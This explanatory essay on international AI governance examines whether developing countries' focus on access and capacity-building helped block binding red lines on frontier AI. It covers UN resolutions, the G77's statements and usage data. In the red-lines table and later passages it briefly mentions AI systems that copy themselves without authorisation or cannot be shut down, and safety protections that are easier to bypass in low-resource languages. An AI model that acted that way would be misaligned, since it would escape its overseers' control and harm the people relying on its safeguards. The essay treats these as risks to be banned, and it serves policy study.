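# Developing countries' priorities and international limits on frontier AI

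## The proposed limits and the forums where they were discussed

International limits on artificial intelligence are rules by which states would jointly ban certain uses of AI, or ban anyone from building or releasing certain kinds of system. Most recent proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. As of December 2026, no binding international agreement on such bans existed. One explanation is the priorities of developing countries, which make up a large majority of the UN's members. Many of them put access to AI, help in building their own capacity and a say in the rules ahead of bans. Some also suspected that limits on frontier AI would make the existing gap with richer countries permanent.

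### Use limits and capability limits

In this debate, a red line is a use or behaviour of AI that every country would prohibit. It remains a proposal until states turn it into a binding limit, meaning a prohibition or ceiling that they must observe under international law.

A use limit forbids people to do a certain thing with AI. A standard example is a ban on social scoring, which would forbid a government to use any model to rate its citizens' conduct and treat them accordingly, but would leave the model legal for other work. A capability limit forbids anyone to build or release a system that can do certain things or that passes a set threshold. For example, a ban could cover developing systems able to copy themselves without human authorisation. A developer can break this kind of limit before anyone has misused the system. The broadest capability limit is a general halt, such as the one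 reported in Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

Campaigners usually make a slightly different distinction, between unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviours. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, describes a behavioural red line as a constraint in the system's design that must hold even when a user instructs the system to cross it. A model would have to refuse every request for help with a biological weapon, including requests worded to trick it. Such a rule can be milder than a capability limit, because in principle a model could keep the relevant knowledge and comply by refusing reliably. But the difference shrinks if developers must show before deployment that a system will not cross the line, as the essay proposes. The essay acknowledges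 that for many systems built on large language models they "probably" cannot, so a regulator who held to that standard would keep those systems off the market.

The distinction matters for developing countries because the two kinds of limit affect different groups. A use limit applies to whoever deploys AI, which could include any government with a police force. A capability limit applies first to the few companies and countries at the frontier, and later to anyone who tries to catch up.

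### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known request for such rules is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced on 22 September 2025 at a high-level meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. According to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and two non-profits, The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), organised the call with 20 partner organisations. The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them operational, "with robust enforcement mechanisms".

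The text commits nobody to a specific red line. Segerie, who directs CeSIA and was a lead organiser, defended the omission, saying that the exact wording "must emerge from a dedicated negotiation". But the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines list ten examples on the campaign's website, six under uses and four under behaviours. The four under behaviours all depend on what a system can do, so they are capability limits in the sense used here.

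| Subject | What the suggested rule would forbid | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Handing launch authority or critical command decisions to AI | Use |
| Autonomous weapons | Weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear accountability | Use |
| Surveillance | Social scoring and mass surveillance | Use |
| Impersonation | Systems that deceive people into believing they are dealing with a human | Use |
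| Children | Generating sexual abuse material; hidden or manipulative interactions with minors | Use |
| Persuasion | Manipulating large populations with systems more persuasive than human experts | Use, above a capability threshold |
| Cyberattack | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Capability |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that help people develop them | Capability |
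| Self-replication | Building or deploying systems able to copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorisation | Capability |
| Termination | Building systems that people could not shut down at once after losing control | Capability |

The organisers think a future treaty should rest on a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body, set up by the parties, to oversee implementation. National governments would write the prohibitions into their own law, license advanced systems and penalise violations. The organisers suggest an international body for verification, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

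Meeting the end-of-2026 deadline would have meant only the start of treaty negotiations, perhaps with a political agreement behind them. The organisers planned for states to endorse some first red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI to arrive at a defined set in July. By the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing ministers would open talks on a treaty. Developing countries' priorities bore directly on this plan because a developing country was hosting the summit and developing countries are the majority in the UN forum.

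More than 200 individuals and 70 organisations had signed the Call at its launch, and its website later listed over 300 individuals and over 90 organisations. Signatories from developing countries include former presidents Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Francisco Sagasti of Peru; Gustavo Béliz, a former Argentine minister; Adetola Salau, an adviser to Nigeria's education minister; and organisations such as Gambia Participates, the Center for Media Research in Nepal and the Bangladesh NGOs Network for Radio and Communication. Several leading Chinese AI scientists also signed. The list is good evidence that prominent people in developing countries favoured red lines, but it is almost no evidence of what their governments would accept, because the organisers invited only individuals and organisations to sign.

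The organisers argued that governments *could* accept red lines because these are "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", since even rivals want to avoid a disaster that crosses borders. If so, a country without its own frontier AI should give up little by supporting them. The explanation based on developing countries' priorities implies that many of these countries did not see red lines that way.

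### The Global South and the Group of 77

The Global South means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. The label is more political than geographical, since India and most of its neighbours lie north of the equator. It covers countries with very different incomes and positions in AI. China is hard to place because its government describes it as a developing country, yet Chinese companies build some of the world's strongest models. A Chinese statement is therefore weak evidence of what a country with no AI industry wants.

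At the UN, most of these countries negotiate through the Group of 77 and China, or G77. Seventy-seven developing countries founded the group in 1964 to promote their shared economic interests, and it now has more than 130 members, over two thirds of the UN's total. The name lists China separately because China works with the group but does not count itself a full member. The G77 usually speaks through one agreed statement, which the country in the chair delivers. Because that statement has to be acceptable to members as different as Singapore and Chad, it can hide much disagreement. A few large developing countries, including Mexico, are not members.

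### The UN track

Governments discussed AI rules mainly at the UN and at a separate series of summits. The UN General Assembly passed two resolutions on non-military AI in 2024, neither of them binding.

The United States proposed the first, resolution 78/265, and China and 122 other countries co-sponsored it, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March, according to the meeting record in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The resolution covered safe and trustworthy AI for development and included a promise to close the AI divide, the gap between countries in computing power, data, skills, models and institutions. It also contained something close to a limit on use. In a passage that the sustainable-development news service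 IISD highlighted, the Assembly called on states "to refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law.

China proposed the second resolution, 78/311, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). It had more than 140 co-sponsors, according to China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). The resolution deals with capacity-building, meaning support that helps a country train people and build the infrastructure and institutions it needs to use, make and govern AI. Member states declared that all countries should enjoy equal opportunities to design, develop and use AI. They encouraged richer states to share knowledge and to transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the owner of the technology free to decline. The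 resolution acknowledges risks from malicious or careless use but does not call for a prohibition.

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. In it they promised a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue. One argument for both was that most existing rule-making took place among small groups of countries. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) puts the number of countries outside the existing international initiatives at 118.

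The Assembly created the two bodies through Resolution 79/325, adopted on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, at most two from any one country, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. The Panel writes a yearly report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The resolution requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe a danger but has no mandate to tell states to ban it.

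The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society, lasting up to two days. Its terms of reference, in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), name seven topics:

- safe, secure and trustworthy systems
- gaps in capacity, including access to AI applications and high-performance computing in developing countries
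- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- compatibility between different countries' approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

Prohibitions have no heading of their own, though a delegate could raise red lines under safety, rights or oversight. The Dialogue also produces no binding outcome. Its co-chairs write a summary that states do not negotiate, and Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* observes that this reduces the summary's political weight. The resolution limits both bodies to the non-military domain, which excludes nuclear command and autonomous weapons, the first two examples on the Global Call's list. States negotiate over autonomous weapons separately, and in November 2026 they agreed to further talks but made no firm commitment, according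 to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The Panel presented a preliminary report there, which gave evidence of harms and made an urgent case for guardrails. Secretary-General António Guterres announced four initiatives. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists them as a child safety pledge, a network for capacity-building, a Global Fund for AI and a scheme for environmental transparency. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, five months after the Global Call's deadline. Its co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which is the step closest to negotiation.

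### The AI summits and the position in December 2026

The summits began outside the UN, with Britain hosting the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Later summits were held in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Each host chose the theme and the guests, and the declarations were voluntary, which made the series quicker than the UN and easier to redirect. At Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to identify risk thresholds for frontier AI, but by New Delhi the focus had shifted to access and development.

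Neither setting had produced a binding limit by December 2026, though some narrower instruments exist. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty open for signature since September 2024, binds the states that ratify it, but it sets general duties on human rights and leaves each party to judge whether a particular use needs a ban. The EU's AI Act prohibits several uses within the EU. All UNESCO members adopted a non-binding recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance in 2021. The presidents of the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, but this was a political statement between two governments.

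AI came up in 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it. Leaders of more than 20 countries asked for binding safety measures that month, as The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported. Yet an agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons was still only a proposal when Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, addressed the Security Council on 23 September. He gave it as an example of a narrow rule that every country could support, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

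### The explanation as a chain

The explanation that runs through developing countries' priorities has four links:

1. Unequal access makes access the first demand. Governments whose countries lack computing power, data and trained people ask for those before they ask for prohibitions.
2. Limits then look like exclusion. To a country without a frontier model, a ceiling on capability seems to protect the countries that already have one.
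3. Agendas shift. Developing countries have the numbers at the UN and a growing role in the summits, so access and capacity-building take up the room that prohibitions might have had.
4. Support for limits thins. Governments that might have backed a binding agreement withhold their signatures or spend their effort elsewhere, and no agreement follows.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. A government may resent the AI divide and still vote to ban social scoring. A summit's agenda may shift towards development because the host wanted a popular summit, even if no one's view of red lines has changed. The argument depends most on the fourth link, so that link needs the most direct evidence, ideally a developing country that declined to support a limit and gave access or exclusion as its reason.

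Two other factors could each explain the lack of an agreement, even if every developing country had wanted one. The first is US opposition. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2026 that talks between countries must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. A treaty on frontier AI without the United States would not cover many of the companies it was meant for. The second is the absence of a crisis. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) says that rapid progress may become politically feasible only after one.

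## Unequal access to AI and the priorities it produced

The first step in the argument is that most developing countries have little AI of their own and therefore want to get more of it before restricting it. Their lack of AI is easy to establish, but the preference is harder to show, because a country without frontier models could also have good reasons to want limits on them.

### The size of the AI divide

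Most AI tools require an internet connection, and about 2 billion people, 24% of the world's population, were offline in 2026. ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimated that 93% of people in high-income countries used the internet, against 32% in low-income countries. Lack of network coverage explains little of the problem worldwide, since 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G signal. One obstacle is price. In the least developed countries, the median mobile data plan costs 6.1% of national income per person, three times the usual affordability target of 2%. Another is phone ownership, since only 57% of people in low-income countries own a phone.

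Microsoft estimates the share of people who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, in a given period. The 2025 figures below come from Microsoft (2026), and those for early 2026 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last row comes from the UN Scientific Panel's November 2026 brief on capacity-building, as reported in Boechat's *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (2026), and appears to continue Microsoft's series.

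| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | South's rate as a share of the North's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 57% |
| July to December 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 57% |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 56% |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 56% |

AI use grew by roughly a quarter in both regions over the year, so the South was not catching up, and its rate stayed at a little over half of the North's. Because the South started from a lower base, the gap widened in percentage points, and news coverage of these numbers stressed that widening, as in Arab News' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). Microsoft's researchers attributed the gap to differences in internet access, basic digital skills and electricity, and also to models that work better in English.

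Rates vary widely around these averages. The two economies with the highest rates in March 2026 were the United Arab Emirates (70.1%) and Singapore (63.4%), both members of the G77 and both well ahead of Norway (48.6%). The estimates are also rough. Microsoft starts with usage data from its own products, then adjusts for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. Those adjustments probably matter most where few people own a computer, which makes the figures for poor countries less certain. The rates also don't distinguish between a person who tried a chatbot once and one who uses it all day.

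The gap in making AI is far wider than the gap in using it. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI estimated that 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. The rest of the world includes Europe, Japan, South Korea and Canada, so developing countries other than China account for an even smaller share. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models. Single companies hold 80% or more of the world market at several steps further up the supply chain: ASML in the machines that print advanced chips, TSMC in making the chips and Nvidia in designing them.

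American companies also had most of the users. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) cites an analysis by the think tank RAND, which found that US language models drew about 93% of visits to the main chatbot websites in August 2025, and Chinese models about 6%. The figures are more than a year old and count only website traffic. They leave out people who run open-weight models, whose trained parameters are free to download, on their own machines. China's share of use in developing countries could therefore be larger than 6%.

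Language limits access to AI even for people who have a phone and an internet connection. Developers build and test models in a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages, although the Scientific Panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 now have enough digital text and online speakers to be included. According to Boechat, the Panel found that models do considerably worse in many African languages than in English or French. It advised governments to test systems in local languages and dialects before using them in public services.

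Models also produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data, and UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, adds that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them. Safeguards designed for one country may also miss scams in another. The Panel gives the example of an East African scam that runs through mobile-money services in local languages. A government that asks for local data and testing is therefore asking for safety as well as access, even if diplomats treat the request as a development issue.

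The Panel's main conclusion is that access is only part of the divide. Countries also differ in their capacity to influence how others develop AI, and that capacity depends on infrastructure, trained people and officials who understand the technology. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The Panel also repeats the figure of 118 countries outside major discussions on AI governance, but this claims more than the original count supports. The count comes from a UN advisory body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which looked at seven prominent initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. It left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the General Assembly's two resolutions of 2024, in which most of the 118 had a voice.

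### What the World Bank and the IMF expect

Governments want access to AI because they expect it to make their countries richer, and international lenders have encouraged them. The World Bank has said that AI could let developing countries achieve a century of development within a decade, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dunya News. For Sub-Saharan Africa, the IMF estimates an economic gain from AI of about 4% within ten years.

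These expectations are very different. If the IMF means that the region's economy would be 4% larger after ten years than it would be without AI, AI would add about 0.4 percentage points to growth each year. That would be welcome, but it would not compress a century into a decade. The World Bank's statement is better read as a possibility than as a forecast.

Both figures come with conditions. The IMF's applies "under the right conditions". The World Bank's depends on countries first closing their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The bank's guidance on AI readiness, as summarised in EconoTimes' *UN Official Warns Unequal AI Access Could Deepen Global Inequality* (2026), also lists locally relevant data and strong institutions. These are most of the things that poor countries have spent decades trying to get. A country that supplied reliable power to every town would grow faster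 with or without AI, so some of the promised gain would come from the electricity itself.

According to the Scientific Panel, AI raises a country's income only after it becomes available, people build it into their work, and it spreads between firms and regions. Each step can fail. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and thousands of patients kept their sight. The screening worked because an existing care network could treat the people the software identified. In a district without eye clinics, the same software would have identified patients who could not get treatment there.

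There is also little direct evidence of how AI affects poor economies. The Panel notes that economic studies concentrate on rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, whereas many workers in low-income countries have informal jobs. Results differ even between rich countries. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. If institutions can change the outcome that much between the United States and Denmark, projections for Chad or Nepal should have wide margins of error.

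Governments have nonetheless made optimistic plans. Morocco's strategy aims to train and certify 200,000 people in AI by 2030, create 50,000 jobs and add 100 billion dirhams to the economy, Boechat reports. A minister who has promised such gains has reason to care about anything that might restrict the supply of AI.

### From a country's position to its priorities

Nearly all the possible gains from AI for a country that builds no frontier models come from using it in clinics, farms, schools and offices. The obstacles are ordinary, visible problems, such as power cuts and a shortage of trained staff, that already harm the country. The dangers of frontier AI depend largely on decisions by a few foreign companies about training data, safeguards and when to release a model. The country's government cannot inspect those models, and often has nobody on its staff who could. With a small budget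 and a small delegation in Geneva, it will sensibly put most of its effort into problems it can do something about.

Nepal comes close to this description. It scored 0.68 out of 100 for the maturity of its AI sector in Oxford Insights' 2025 index, according to *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?* (Sidgel, 2026). Sidgel, who runs Digital Rights Nepal, describes a strong push by government and business to profit from AI, with a new national AI policy and rules for data centres. Sidgel says discussion of safety, human rights and the AI divide itself remains "overshadowed".

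The argument explains well why developing countries put access first, but it explains much less convincingly why a country would resist limits on frontier AI.

Having no influence over frontier companies is a reason to want an international rule. The United States can regulate OpenAI and China can regulate Alibaba, but Nepal can do neither, and a treaty is one of the few ways it could constrain them. Nepal also has more to lose from some failures. The Scientific Panel considers the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to the misuse of AI because it has less capacity to withstand and repair the damage. Such a country might reasonably want both more access and stricter limits. Barbados acted on similar concerns when it co-hosted a special summit on AI safety with the UN in Bridgetown in November 2026.

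The other reason is that access to AI differs from access to frontier AI. In its capacity-building brief, published just before the Bridgetown summit, the Panel set out three routes for a country: using existing systems, running or adapting openly available models, and building its own. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the Panel called the economy-wide productivity gains of frontier models "uncertain" and pointed to narrower systems and adapted open-weight models as ways to benefit now. A country can adapt a language model at modest cost with rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. According to the Panel, data and its governance have the highest reuse value but attract the least investment. In the same passage, it said that effective guardrails should be in place for frontier models before and during their deployment. The Panel evidently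 saw no contradiction in asking for both capacity-building and guardrails, but it may be friendlier to limits than many governments are, since one of its co-chairs, Maria Ressa, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

If the Panel is right, most capability limits would not affect a poor country's immediate needs. A ban on systems that can copy themselves without permission, for example, would not restrict a crop-disease app in Uganda. The main conflict is over open-weight models. They appeal to developing countries because sensitive data can stay in the country and the producer cannot withdraw the model later. For the same reasons, the producer can do almost nothing about misuse after release, and anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Once open models have dangerous capabilities, a rule against releasing such systems would therefore fall hardest on the kind of model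 that many developing countries most want to keep.

These governments wanted more than access to AI. The Panel warns that countries which rely on foreign models, cloud services and data may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. A supplier can also withdraw access. In 2026 the US government restricted access to advanced models, and although it soon lifted the restrictions, they led to calls in India for faster work on home-grown AI.

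Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, put this point in political terms when she told the Security Council in September 2026 that developing countries must be more than "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive norms that they had too little part in writing. Her complaint was about who writes the rules, so a red line that her government had helped to draft would address it, at least in principle, but free access to chatbots would not.

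### Whether the public agrees

Citizens of developing countries may want something different from what their ministers ask for, and organised groups in these countries have asked for more than access. Before the Global Dialogue in July 2026, two networks of civil society organisations from the Global South, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued a joint statement that Lean describes. They called for a global public computing facility that researchers in developing countries could use, and for support for locally led models. They also called for a worldwide moratorium on selling or using AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and named remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons.

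The two demands are compatible, partly because the list covers only uses of AI. The moratorium would restrain police forces and armies, including those of developing countries, but would have little effect on a local AI developer unless it sold to them. The statement is weaker evidence on capability limits. It calls for AI innovation to follow the precautionary principle, which could support a ceiling on frontier systems, but it mainly objects that AI development exploits the Global South's labour, minerals, land, energy and water, while communities there lack the power to shape AI or benefit from it. It also comes from campaigners on digital rights and justice, who may represent the average voter no better than their ministers do.

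Online opinion polls are limited evidence of how much people in low-income countries want AI, because only 32% of them use the internet and the polls cannot reach the rest. Weighting the answers by age or sex does not fully correct for this, because people who are online may think differently from people of the same age and sex who are not. Worldwide, according to ITU, 63% of rural residents are online compared with 82% of urban residents, and women and older people are less likely to be online than men and young people. Respondents are also more likely to have used AI than people who are offline. If users like it better than non-users do, an online poll will exaggerate how much a poor country wants it.

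Face-to-face interviews would reach more people, but the answers would still depend on how respondents understood the question. Sidgel writes that many people in Nepal see AI mainly as a tool for generating content and equate it with ChatGPT. Someone who sees AI this way and favours "strict rules for AI" may be thinking of fake videos or children's homework, so their answer would be weak evidence that they want their government to support a ban on self-replicating systems.

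## How the Group of 77 shaped the UN agenda on AI

A developing country usually has to get its needs into a G77 statement before they can influence a UN resolution, and more than 130 governments must accept that statement. Demands that suit every member get in easily, but one that troubles even a few members may never appear, however much the others want it.

### How the group agrees on a statement

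The Group of 77's chair changes every year. Iraq held it in 2025, and Uruguay took over in 2026. Another member may handle a particular negotiation, as Kenya did during eight months of talks on AI in 2025. Diplomats from the member countries settle the wording of the group's statements in private, by consensus, before the statements are read out.

At a meeting of the group in September 2025, an official from the Maldives regretted that the group's yearly declaration had no stronger language on debt relief, although 64 members, nearly half, were at risk of debt distress (Naeem, 2026, *37th Annual Meeting of Senior Officials of the Group of 77*). Members had not had enough time to discuss the proposals, so the group had no position on them. The official also dissociated the Maldives from two paragraphs about the Chagos Archipelago, but still joined the consensus on the declaration. A member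 can therefore accept a declaration while objecting to parts of it, but the group takes no position on questions its members have not worked through, even on a subject as close to its purpose as debt.

Members can readily agree to ask for finance under these rules because richer countries would pay and no member has to give anything up. A ban on social scoring or mass surveillance would restrict members' own police forces and ministries, and a limit on frontier models would restrict China. If any member objected, the group would probably have no position. This is an inference from how the group works, because its internal talks are private and outsiders cannot tell whether any member ever proposed an AI ban.

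The group also makes its main requests outside discussions of AI. In the Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2025), while discussing the UN's development goals in general, foreign ministers asked developed countries for more help with "the transfer of technology, capacity building and financing". The same requests recur in most of the group's statements on AI. They express a long-standing position on development, so they are weak evidence that members weighed access to AI against bans and chose access.

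### The negotiation of resolution 79/325

In January 2025, the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain began leading talks on the resolution that created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. On 17 January, the Group of 77 (2025) opened with the digital divide and said the Panel should help states take advantage of AI's opportunities. On 19 February, the Group of 77 (2025) suggested subjects for the Panel to study. It gave five examples under opportunities, such as AI for the UN's development goals, and only one under risks, "potential risks of emerging systems".

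The group wanted the Panel to resemble the IPCC, the UN's climate science body, with government representatives in the plenary and leaders elected by states. It wanted the Dialogue to have a separate track for governments, leading to policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks. On 14 March the Group of 77 (2025) "strongly" rejected a selection committee for the Panel's experts and any plan to build the Dialogue from existing meetings. It also opposed moving the Dialogue to a new location every year, because that would make it harder for developing countries to take part.

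The Group of 77 lost most of these arguments. The Panel's members are independent experts whose names the Secretary-General proposes. The Dialogue is held alongside other UN conferences, alternating between Geneva and New York, and produces only a summary by the co-chairs. The outcome was closer to what the European Union wanted. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the EU had consistently given priority to the Panel's independence and to a Dialogue open to participants outside government.

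The group did better on the purpose of the two bodies. States set up the Dialogue to advance the UN's development goals and close digital divides, and made access to AI one of its topics. The UN General Assembly separately stressed that both bodies would help improve capacity-building, but it provided no new money. The secretariat works "within existing resources", and the Assembly could only encourage donors to pay for delegates' travel. When the resolution passed without a vote on 26 August, the Group of 77 (2025) warned other states not to mistake its flexibility for a willingness to compromise on its core priorities, above all capacity-building.

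These talks support only part of the explanation for the missing agreement on red lines. The group did put development first, but it also asked for a Dialogue with stronger results than the one it got, and governments could have negotiated red lines more easily in such a forum. It was not asking for binding rules, since it expected governments to discuss "voluntary commitments" there.

A late change to the draft probably mattered more for red lines than any of the group's proposals. The third revision would have asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint two diplomats to lead consultations on an AI governance resolution. That request had been removed by 17 July, according to *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. In the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue instead consult governments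 on "common understandings on priority areas", which feed into a later review of the Global Digital Compact. A governance resolution would not have been binding either, but states would have negotiated it line by line, and any of them could have proposed a paragraph on red lines. The drafts do not identify which states were behind each change, so they are not evidence that the G77 wanted this one.

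The UN General Assembly's negotiators also widened the exclusion of military AI in stages. In the second revision, they only described the Compact's commitments as belonging to the non-military domain. In the third, published on 24 June, they explicitly limited the resolution itself to that domain, as Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* noted. By the fourth, they had extended the limit to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do. The G77 had asked in March for both bodies to stay focused on sustainable development, which fits the exclusion, but it did not ask for the exclusion in its public statements during the talks.

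### What the group asked of the Dialogue

After the resolution passed, the Group of 77 commented on each stage of the Dialogue's preparation. It asked for practical results at the launch on 25 September (Group of 77, 2025), restated its priorities at the first consultations on 13 January (Group of 77, 2026), and commented on the draft programme on 8 April (Group of 77, 2026). The co-chairs had sorted the Dialogue's topics into four clusters and held two sessions on them in May. The group addressed AI's wider implications and the AI divide on 8 May (Group of 77, 2026), and safe AI and human rights on 13 May (Group of 77, 2026). Uruguay spoke for the group at the Dialogue itself on 6 and 7 July (Group of 77, 2026).

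| Statement | Capacity-building | Finance | Technology transfer | Policy space | Safety | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, launch | A priority | Affordable and sustainable | A priority | Not mentioned | AI should be trustworthy and ethical | None |
| January 2026, first consultations | Must accompany governance | Adequate | From developed to developing countries | Freedom to pursue national priorities | AI should be reliable and explainable | None |
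| April 2026, draft programme | A main priority | More attention to funding, including the Global Fund | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Accountability of companies only | None |
| 8 May 2026, implications and the AI divide | At the centre of international efforts | Adequate and predictable | On fair and equitable terms | Yes | Voluntary approaches are not enough | None |
| 13 May 2026, safe AI and human rights | Must accompany oversight | Better access | On concessional terms | No single model of governance | Human oversight, transparency, accountable companies | None |
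| July 2026, Geneva | A permanent pillar of cooperation | Voluntary options put into practice | An integral part of cooperation | Yes | Oversight and safeguards are essential, with support | None |

In Geneva, the group called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It proposed to measure the Dialogue's success by whether more developing countries gained access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. By that measure, the Dialogue would have failed if it had agreed on a full set of red lines and nothing else.

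The group did not mention bans at the 13 May session, although its subject was safe AI and human rights. It asked for human oversight, transparency and stronger accountability for technology companies. It also said there was "no one-size-fits-all model" for governing AI and objected to standards that many countries could not implement. Rejecting a single model is in tension with red lines, which are by definition the same for everyone. The concern about implementation is less of an obstacle, because a ban on self-replicating systems would require very little of a government with no frontier developer in its territory, whereas detailed rules on testing and documentation could overwhelm a small regulator.

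On the same day, the group said that talk of oversight would mean little without practical work to narrow the digital divides, a point it repeated more mildly in Geneva. This was the closest it came to proposing a bargain in which developing countries would accept oversight and richer ones would pay for capacity. It never offered to support a ban in return for funds or threatened to block one without them.

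The group made its strongest statement in favour of regulation on 8 May, when it said that voluntary approaches alone "are insufficient to address systemic risks". This went further than its position in early 2025, when it listed voluntary commitments among the things governments should discuss. But it did not say whether it wanted national laws or a treaty, and it probably did not mean the systemic risks that worry frontier researchers, since the surrounding sentences concern biased algorithms, lack of transparency, discrimination, and the misuse of AI for surveillance and manipulation. The statement therefore supports limits on how AI is used much more clearly than limits on its capabilities.

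In the same statement the group warned that measures restricting technology flows could widen the AI divide and "must be carefully examined". It probably meant sanctions and export controls, such as the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. A month earlier the group had asked for a discussion of "unilateral coercive measures", the UN term for sanctions that states impose without the Security Council's approval. Taken literally, the warning would also cover a treaty against releasing powerful open-weight models, since that would restrict technology flows too. But a treaty that the group's members had helped negotiate would not be unilateral, and the group asked for restrictions to be examined rather than rejected.

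The priorities chosen by the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank for developing countries, indicate more clearly how safety ranked. The Dialogue's co-chairs had invited stakeholders to pick up to four of the resolution's seven topics. The South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) listed capacity-building, AI's wider implications, human rights and open-source AI, but not safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The organisation still wanted the Dialogue to look for ways to develop common baselines for safety and trust. In July its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) repeated the G77's line about development almost word for word. It went further than the group by asking for mandatory technology transfer, and it also called for developing countries to help set safety approaches and evaluation methods.

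### How much the silence on bans reveals

The group did not mention any prohibitions in six statements over ten months. The April statement is the most informative because it listed subjects the group thought the programme had missed or neglected, including finance, the environment, jobs, sanctions, corporate accountability and practical uses of AI in farming, health and education. A member government that cared strongly about red lines could have tried to add them.

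Even so, the absence of bans from a G77 statement does not show that members opposed them. Members may have disagreed about bans or left them to other channels. For example, developing countries usually coordinate on disarmament through the Non-Aligned Movement, a separate grouping, so their views on autonomous weapons would more likely appear there. Members could also act outside the G77, as Barbados did when it co-hosted the Bridgetown summit.

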